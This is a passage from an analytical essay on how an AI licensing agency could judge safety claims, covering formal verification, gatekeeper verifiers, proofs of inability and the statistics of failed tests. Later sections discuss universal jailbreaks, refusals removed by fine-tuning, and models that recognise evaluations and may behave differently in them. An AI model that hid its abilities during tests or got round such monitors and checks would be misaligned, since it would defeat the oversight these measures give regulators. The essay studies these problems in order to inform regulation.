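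It then adds the result to the context *x* and starts again. The predictor answers every question honestly and has no goal of its own, but the combined system pursues *G* as persistently as any agent, and does so more effectively as the predictor improves.

Bengio and colleagues accept this. They state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent, and they exclude both deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds from their argument. LawZero is itself working on agentic versions. It argues that any agency should sit in separate code that people can audit, with the predictor checking proposed actions for harm. This is a real improvement because an auditor can read a goal written in a program, while nobody can reliably read one from the billions of numbers in a neural network.

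The reply works only while the operator keeps the check. Someone with a copy of the predictor could write the same loop and leave the check out. The check is a safeguard in Kletz's sense, like the water spray, and the hazard it controls is the predictor's ability to identify which actions work. The predictor would pass an architecture test applied to it alone, but that test would not assess an agent that somebody built from it a week later.

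A similar problem arises when a safe component is added to an unsafe system. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing commercial models. LawZero argues that an honest predictor would judge another system's actions more accurately and block the harmful ones. It may well do so, since a guardrail without goals of its own has less reason to let a harmful action through. But the commercial model keeps whatever goals and abilities it had. The guardrail can recognise only the dangers it can predict from its data, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data would be good enough. The developer could fairly claim to have improved the system's safeguards, but not to have made its architecture fundamentally safe.

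Retraining is the hardest case for this criterion. A developer could take a finished Scientist AI and train it further, this time rewarding it for results in the world. The architecture and most of what the model had learned would stay the same, but the protection against hidden goals would be gone. Proponents can answer that the theorem covers only models trained under its conditions, so the retrained model counts as a new system, much as it would have under the model bill's permit rules. In chemical regulation, the EPA's strictest programme similarly includes formal management of changes to plants. Treating the retrained model as a new system is of little use once copies are public, since the people retraining them may never apply for a permit. The owner of a helium purifier could also put the carbon back, but only by rebuilding part of the plant.

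Under the IAEA's definition, a system is inherently safe against a hazard only if no later change can bring the hazard back. Probably no neural network could meet that definition for the hazard of acquiring goals. The regulator would have to limit any claim of inherent safety to a particular version of a system in a particular setting, and control changes to both.

### What an inspector could check

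If the claim is limited in that way, an inspector could examine the system's components, the connections between them, and the objective its developers used in training.

The inspector would ask which components are neural networks and which are ordinary code, and whether any goal appears in the code. The connections include tools, internet access, passwords, links to other models, and any memory kept between questions. Bengio and colleagues specify a predictor that keeps no such memory, which makes it harder for the predictor to carry out a plan over many answers. An engineer could verify most of this from the code and a network diagram, much as the IAEA wanted. The inspector would have to check again whenever the operator connected something new.

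The training objective is harder to verify because it leaves no clear mark on the finished model. The inspector would need the training code, the data, and records of how the developer chose between saved versions. The records of that choice matter because a company could follow every rule during training and still select for influence over people, by releasing several versions on trial and keeping the one whose users came back most often. The developer would have to supply these records, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leaves documentation and testing to the applicant.

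An inspector can learn very little about today's large language models from their architecture. Their main component is one large network of similar layers, and much the same diagram describes a model that can barely write a paragraph and one that can break into computer systems, because the difference is in the learned numbers. The connections are easier to inspect, but customers add their own tools after the model leaves the developer. Developers commonly reward these models for approval or for completing tasks, and both objectives clearly break the rule of consequence-invariance. But a small, harmless chatbot trained the same way breaks it too. To find out what a particular model can do, the inspector has to test how it behaves.

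## Mathematical proof that a system is aligned

Under the second of the five tests, the agency would consider whether there are mathematical proofs that a system is robustly aligned. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a system that behaves well on a million test inputs may still fail on the next one. Engineers have long used such proofs, known as formal verification, to check chip designs and critical software. But a proof establishes only the exact statement being proved, and nobody has yet expressed "this system acts as its developers and users intend" mathematically.

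### World model, specification and verifier

Such a proof needs a specification, a world model and a verifier. For a thermostat, the specification might be that the room never goes above 30°C. The world model describes how fast the heater warms the room and how hot the weather can get. The verifier is a program that checks whether the thermostat meets the specification in every situation the model allows. Without a world model, the designer could still prove that the thermostat switches the heater off whenever its sensor reads 30°C, but the room could overheat anyway if the sensor sat in a draught.

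*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to build safety-critical AI systems around the same three components, and grades each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
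| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that hunts for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A developer can combine a high level of one component with a low level of another. For example, a perfect proof may rest on a level 1 world model, a simulator that nobody can inspect, so the guarantee is only as good as the simulator. For the verifier, the paper treats level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee. At that level, the developer knows how much of the system's behaviour the checks have not covered. Ordinary safety testing falls well short of this level. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of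 detailed evaluation.

In the approach the paper describes, the verifier has to approve an output before it can affect the world. The proof therefore need not establish anything about the AI model's internal workings, and the whole arrangement could meet its specification even if the model were badly misaligned. In the terms of the previous section, the verifier is a safeguard that leaves the hazard unchanged. The agency would have to decide whether the "system" in the second test means the model alone or the model together with its verifier. Developers are much more likely to be able to prove something about the two together.

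### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a more radical proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful computers to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys agreed rules. Computer scientists call such a program proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Producing it requires discovering a suitable algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specification with help from AI, and leave most of the remaining work to AI.

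The rules would also apply to physical equipment. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before acting, so the plot could fail at any stage. They compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce the decision.

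Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people deploy in such a world will "generally not be neural networks", whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. Developers would use a neural network to learn a task, and other AI tools would then convert what it learned into ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are especially good at learning, but other kinds of program can run just as efficiently afterwards. They gave no example of a language model converted in this way. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but considers it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. If he is right, companies will keep deploying neural networks, and any proof will have to be about the networks themselves.

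### A small network and a loose proof

Most neural networks contain simple units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. A common type is the ReLU, where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them make a tiny network:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), with *x* between 0 and 2

Suppose the specification is that *f* never exceeds 1.5. Up to *x* = 1, the second ReLU gives 0 and *f* equals *x*. Beyond that point, *f* equals *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. The true range of *f* is therefore [0, 1], so the specification holds.

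A simple verifier might use interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity can take. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a minimum of 0 − 1 and a maximum of 2 − 0, so the verifier proves that *f* lies in [−1, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to show that *f* stays below 1.5. The method loses precision because it combines the largest value of the first ReLU, which occurs at *x* = 2, with the smallest value of the second, which occurs only when *x* is 1 or less.

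The verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the input range into pieces. Between 1 and 2, pieces of width *h* give the bounds [1 − *h*, 1 + *h*], so two pieces of width 0.5 are enough to prove the specification there. A single piece is enough between 0 and 1. Proving that *f* never exceeds 1.01 takes a hundred pieces between 1 and 2. For a network with ten inputs, splitting each input's range into a hundred pieces would produce 10^20 boxes to check.

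Alternatively, the verifier can consider each combination of ReLUs being on or off separately, as in the calculation of the true range. That gives an exact answer, but a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2^*n* cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Good verifiers rule out most cases without examining them, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case with every known method.

In a well-known early success in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to 45 networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. For most of the networks, they proved that if the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network would not output that the way was clear. Later verifiers have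 handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, the learned numbers in a network. Those proofs usually show that tiny changes to a particular picture will not change its label, so each proof covers one picture and its near copies.

Understanding how a network works can make proofs about it shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that they had trained to pick the largest number from a list. Running a model on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. They instead worked out how the models find the largest number, and used this knowledge to prove minimum levels of accuracy with less computation. The better their account of a model matched what it did, the closer the proven minimum was to the model's true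 accuracy.

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was that any simplified account of a network leaves small errors with no pattern. A proof has to assume the worst about each error, and, as in interval arithmetic, the worst cases add up even though they would rarely occur together. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases. Their transformers had a single layer and lacked some standard parts, whereas GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters.

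Larger computers and better methods will raise these sizes. But all of these proofs cover only the relation between a network's numerical inputs and outputs, not what the outputs cause in the world.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that proofs of safety are impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone could build a safe system, "proving it as such would still be impossible". Rice's theorem, published in 1953, may seem to support this. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

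Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete its user's files. For any program *P*, someone could write a new program that runs *P* in isolation, where it cannot touch the files, and deletes them once *P* finishes. The new program deletes the files only if *P* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

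This means the agency cannot have a checker that always answers correctly, for every AI system, whether it is safe, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. Anyone can prove that a program which prints one word and stops will not delete any files. A general checker is also possible if it may answer "don't know", as interval arithmetic in effect does when its bounds are too loose. Developers can also design their programs so that proofs are easy to find, for example by avoiding loops that might never end.

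The agency could refuse permission unless the developer supplied a proof, so it would only need to check the proof. Checking is a mechanical task that always ends, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker that takes only 300 lines of code. Some safe systems would be refused because nobody had found a proof for them, but this drawback does not make the rule logically impossible.

A neural network with inputs of limited length is simpler than a program in general, because it always finishes running and has a finite number of possible inputs. Trying every input would settle any question about its outputs, but a language model that accepts 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs, far too many to try. An agent that writes and runs new programs is even harder to verify, because the verifier has to deal with whatever the agent writes. Tegmark and Omohundro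 would let it run only programs that come with their own proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro use logic to argue that proof is the only route to safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is right for a completely described machine. But the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so a failed search for a proof does not show that a system is unsafe.

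Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* identifies another limit. It uses strict definitions, under which a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. A system that is both cannot match or exceed human ability in every case. An agency could accept this limit, since a system can be safe and useful without solving every problem that a person can.

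### Objections from the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the worst dangers of AI are physical and social. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land safely or that the computer would not short-circuit. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect verification of the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

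Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that a verifier would need to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial measurements. Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. Hatfield-Dodds remarks that proposals of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

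Defenders reply that a useful proof can be much narrower. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that its software always does so would not require simulating bodies. But the list would not include a pathogen that an AI had just invented. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that verification.

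Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even though it leaves the actual temperature open. Verification experts call this a sound over-approximation, because the model allows for everything that can happen and some things that cannot. Modellers can also leave out detail that does not matter. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot was good enough to beat most human players.

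The interval example shows where this reply is weakest, because the bounds [−1, 2] are a sound over-approximation of *f* but prove nothing useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and another comment called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". A cautious model might allow people to react to a chatbot's message in any way, including disastrous ones, so the verifier could never approve even a harmless message. A more realistic model would let some messages through, but it might be wrong about somebody. A model of a heating system can easily be both sound and precise enough to be useful, but there may be no such model for persuasion.

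Dickson also accuses the field of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, now the science and technology lead of the British programme that Dalrymple founded, replies that the approach does not depend on this, because the specification can itself refer to the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with probability at least

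(1 − *ε*)^*n*

After 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only about 37% if the chance of error per step is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if it is one in a million. The formula is most useful for short tasks and well-understood environments, but a developer would probably want a top-tier agent to work for days in environments that nobody has modelled.

Ammann accepts that it is difficult to guarantee a system's behavior for long periods. She suggests verifying it for a short period at a time, with a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup when events no longer match the model. Every such guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can detect when they fail, so one critic's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is unfair. Deciding what the backup should do is harder. A self-driving car can pull over, but if an agent has just sent a persuasive message to a million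 people, no backup can take it back.

The possibility that physics itself is wrong matters less. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that current theories are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, and that the specification can forbid the system from leaving those conditions. It also concedes that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells.

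Dickson's last objection is that a proof may not describe the machine in use. Even if a customer can fully check a proof about a DNA synthesiser, their machine may contain a defect or a hidden modification. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the proof describes the model that is answering. He concludes that relying on such proofs would require intensive and continuous inspection. This is a serious problem for the public and rival governments, but less so for a licensing agency, which could inspect the data centre and compare the model running there with the one in the licence application.

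The best general reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets others see and criticise them. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not help a developer persuade an agency that the assumptions are true.

### AI writes the proofs, but people still have to specify "aligned"

Until recently, writing proofs took so much labour that this alone was reason enough to doubt anyone would verify a large system. That has changed quickly. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of a standard set of theorems in 2020, and a system from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that a computer could check. By late 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of hard research-level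 theorems, the kind of revolution Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted.

One reason for the progress is that AI can break a proof into parts. If finding a proof means making 40 yes-or-no choices correctly, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to search. If the prover can split the task into two independent parts of 20 choices each, the total falls to about 2.1 million.

A small, simple program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that a proof is much harder to cheat on than a set of tests. An AI that writes code to pass tests can exploit whatever the tests leave out, but a proof has to hold for every case.

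As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 research plan, Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For some tasks the specification is easy to write. A program translated from one programming language into another should do the same as the original, and a computer should admit nobody without the right password. There are several ways to specify "aligned", but each has a gap.

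A developer could list forbidden outcomes, such as harm to people, but these would be hard to specify precisely because "harm" has many borderline cases, and whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life. Forbidding advice that the AI believes is harmful would require the verifier to have a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. A list of prohibitions also doesn't fully define alignment, because a system that never does anything would satisfy it. People want an aligned system to carry out their intentions, including those they state badly.

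Another approach is to learn the specification from human behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data would fit more than one account of what people want. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or fear the lift. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning tries to handle this by treating the AI and the person as partners with the same aims, which only the person knows. This gives the AI a reason to ask questions and accept correction. A proof that the AI plays its part well would still depend on an assumption about how people's behaviour reveals their aims.

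Developers often use a measurable proxy that usually correlates with what they want. For example, they might use customer satisfaction as a proxy for honest advice. A powerful system that optimises for the proxy may raise it in ways unrelated to the original purpose, such as flattery. A proof would make this worse in one respect, because the developer could prove that the system met the wrong specification.

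AI can help here too, for instance by finding situations where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can choose between them. But a computer can check a proof only against a specification, and no formal standard exists for checking the specification itself, so people have to read it and judge whether it means what they intended. For the word "robustly" in the second test, they would have to judge this for situations that neither they nor the system have met.

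It may be possible to specify part of the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car, for example in terms of collisions, without defining mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. A developer might similarly prove that an agent cannot send data outside a particular network. That proof would be valuable for containment, but it would not show what the agent would do if it got out.

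### The British programme in 2026

Mowshowitz answered no to the second test but allowed for one exception, Dalrymple's approach. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed it with £59 million under the name Safeguarded AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks what the AI proposes to do.

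The programme has since moved away from that aim. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it would no longer fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for it. Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities needed. The £18 million set aside for this work went into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

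ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to show a much safer way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. They were based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved it. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

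Ammann's May 2026 plan states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The programme's first application is cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Some of the earlier theoretical work continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an Oxford team working on the formal certification of AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

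This is a sensible response to AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws, since verified software has fewer flaws. But it does not bring a proof of alignment much closer. The programme now mainly aims to prove things about the software that AI writes or attacks, and Ammann notes that even this depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI systems doing the work are. She also lists Dickson's problem of matching a proof to the right system as unsolved. Mowshowitz's exception was reasonable in 2024, but the programme he had in mind no longer mainly aims to produce a proof for frontier systems.

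### What existing certificates cover

Governments and industries already have procedures for accepting mathematical proof as evidence. The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, has seven levels of assurance. At the highest, EAL7, the developer must provide a formal model of the product's security policy and a formal description of its high-level design, and prove that the two agree. Even this level does not require a proof about the code itself. One of the few products to reach it was a data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT, which has the one-sentence security requirement that information can pass between two networks in only one direction.

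The level measures how thoroughly an evaluator has checked the claims, which can be modest. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth level in 2002, under requirements that assumed its users were well managed and not hostile. The certificate was accurate but of little use to anyone worried about determined attackers. An AI developer could obtain an equally accurate proof of alignment by assuming that users never try to misuse the system.

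The seL4 microkernel, the small central part of an operating system, went beyond EAL7. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behaved exactly as its specification required. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the whole project took roughly 20 person-years. It assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code were correct, though later work removed some of these assumptions. An American military research programme then used seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter. Ammann reports that the components withstood repeated attempts by expert teams to break in. This is good evidence that proofs can hold in real-world use when the property concerns software and the specification is precise.

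Aviation authorities make the most routine use of formal methods. Since 2011, a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has let manufacturers replace some tests with proofs. Manufacturers must justify the method and its assumptions, and must still run tests on the actual hardware. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some tests of individual program units for the A380. American and European regulators accept the standard as a way to show that software meets its requirements, which come from a separate assessment of what could go wrong with the aircraft. They do not require anyone to prove that an aircraft is safe.

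An AI agency could likewise require proofs for the parts of a system where the method works, such as the software that confines an agent or controls who can copy a model's weights, and publish the properties those parts must have. It would have to judge the neural network on other evidence. The second test mentions only proofs of robust alignment, but the agency could also give credit for these narrower proofs.

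## What "inherently unable" means and how inability could be shown

The last three of the five tests depend on the phrase "inherently unable", but Mowshowitz reports no definition of it. A workable definition is that a system is inherently unable to do something if it still fails after determined people have tried to elicit or add the ability. This is much harder to show than ordinary failure, because someone who asks a chatbot for a dangerous recipe and gets nothing useful cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but didn't provide it.

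### Four reasons for a useless answer

A model may fail to give the recipe for any of these reasons:

- It never learned the ability, because its training data left the subject out or because the model is too weak for the task.
- It learned the ability, but its developer removed it, usually through further training meant to make the model forget.
- It has the ability but refuses, because its developer trained it to decline such requests.
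- It has the ability and would answer, but separate software blocks the request or the reply.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 is for general use, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place on some topics. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A member of the public who tested Fable 5 on a topic that Opus 4.8 handles would be measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

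The company kept two versions of its later models too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one. In its *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 has safeguards meant to prevent this. They may make it safe enough to sell, but they do not make it inherently unable to give such help.

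The four conditions differ most in what happens when someone changes the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a bill on frontier models, had a useful definition of such changes, which it called post-training modifications. In the bill's April text, the term covered more training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software.

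| Condition | What would give someone the ability | Survives modification? | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Teaching the model, or giving it tools to find what it lacks | Often | Much the same |
| Removed | Further training, perhaps much less than teaching from scratch | Uncertain | Uncertain, and anyone can try |
| Refuses | A little further training, or a clever prompt | Rarely | Unreliable |
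| Blocked | Running the model without the filter | No | No protection |

An ability that the model never learned is the hardest to obtain, because anyone who wants to teach it to the model must supply the missing information. A group that already had good instructions for making a nerve agent would need the model less. But a model can still have an ability when the relevant information is missing from its training data. A model trained on a lot of ordinary chemistry may work out what was left out, and a model with web access can look it up.

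Removal is less certain, because training a model to forget may only make the knowledge harder to reach. Researchers have tested removal mainly on weapons knowledge, which the next section covers.

Refusal is weaker still, because a little further training may be enough to change it. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection roughly estimated at 200,000 tokens, or word fragments. GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. These numbers concern behaviour in general, and teaching a model a difficult skill presumably takes more training than changing a habit such as refusal.

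No system can withstand unlimited modification, because with enough computing power someone could overwrite everything it had learned. A definition of inability therefore needs a point at which the changed system counts as a new one. Under the June text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model became a new one when someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. The committee then proposed a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly a third of the training compute of a model at the bill's threshold. If the fine-tuning used less than that, the original developer stayed responsible.

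Both limits were very high. A quarter of 10^26 operations is more than the estimated total for GPT-4, and the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much retraining by other people. An agency could choose a lower limit, such as the amount a small criminal group could afford. A finding of inability would then mean that the system can't do the task after any modification costing up to that amount, which a developer might have some hope of showing.

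### When the weights are public

Refusal and blocking both depend on the developer keeping control of the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, the filter stays on the company's computers because it is a separate program. The published model still refuses, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. This is the technical basis for Mowshowitz's view, described earlier, that an open model could hardly meet the conditions for a high-concern permit.

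The release is also permanent. The model bill directed officials to consider that an open system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if someone later found it to be dangerous. The released weights don't change, but people keep finding better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to train, so attempts to make the model do something dangerous may succeed in its third year even if they all failed in its first month. The developer of a closed model can add a filter when someone finds a new method, but the developer of an open model can't add one to copies people have already downloaded, so a finding that an open model is unable has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet.

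Open weights make inability easier to investigate. Independent researchers can try any modification without the developer's permission and publish what they find. Years of failed attempts by many groups would be better evidence of inability than a few weeks of testing inside a company. But this evidence is available only after release, when it is too late to act on a bad result. An agency could get some of the benefit by giving outside experts full access to the weights before release.

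Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the theft may stay secret. A model that really cannot do harm does not need close guarding, which suggests a simple check on any claim of inability: would it matter if the weights leaked? The April text of SB 1047 seems to reflect this reasoning. It counted the theft or escape of a model's weights as a safety incident only if the developer had not made a positive safety determination, the bill's term for a finding that the model lacked hazardous capabilities.

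### Tests without a ceiling

Test results give a lower bound on ability, because a model can do at least what it did in the test. Evaluators can try to find an upper bound by setting tasks too hard for the model, but they may run out of hard enough tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound quickly. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR concluded that it could not set a bound with these tasks and would need to develop more hard ones.

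METR found that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. It judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But that judgement rested partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and METR said it would need more time and evaluations to be confident. After testing Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

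Anthropic expressed similar doubt when it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. These statements are sensible, come from people who know the models well, and may all be correct. An agency would still have to decide whether "unlikely" is enough for a specific finding that a system is inherently unable.

### What 300 failures can prove

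Statistics can turn a run of failures into an upper bound. Suppose evaluators make *n* independent attempts at a task and every one fails. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the evaluators would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

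A success rate just under 1% may be far too high for a dangerous ability. Even at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, people who made 100,000 attempts after the model's release could expect about 10 successes, but the evaluators would have a 97% chance of seeing none in 300 attempts. The table applies the formula to different numbers of attempts, and the last column assumes that the true rate is as high as the bound allows.

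| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Successes to expect in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 7.6% | About 7,600 |
| 300 | 1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 0.05 |

Evaluators would need about six million failures in a row to be reasonably sure that 100,000 later attempts would probably all fail. They could run that many attempts on short questions that a computer can mark, but not on tasks that take an agent several days or require laboratory work.

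A few successes matter more if the user can recognise them. A hacker knows at once when an attack has worked and can ignore the thousands that failed, but someone with 10 correct recipes for a pathogen among 100,000 wrong ones would have no easy way to find them. An agency could therefore accept a higher bound for some weapons tasks than for cyberattacks or replication, where the computer shows whether an attempt worked.

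The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those that people will make later. Weak elicitation breaks both assumptions. Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. If evaluators forget to give an agent a tool it needs, all 300 attempts fail for the same reason, and the last 299 add almost no information. A criminal who supplies the tool may succeed nearly every time, even though the 1% bound was correct for the evaluators' method.

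Testers can fail for hours to get around a model's safeguards and then succeed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looks for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. Between one generation of models and the next, the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. But every system they tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. A tester who stopped after the first hour might have reported that the newer model's safeguards held.

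### Models that recognise a test

A model might also try less hard in a test than it would for a real user. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines evaluation awareness as models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result, and calls it a key issue for model evaluations in general. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, AISI's paper found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in a pre-release test.

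A model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in a test. An invariant model could recognise every test without its awareness distorting the results.

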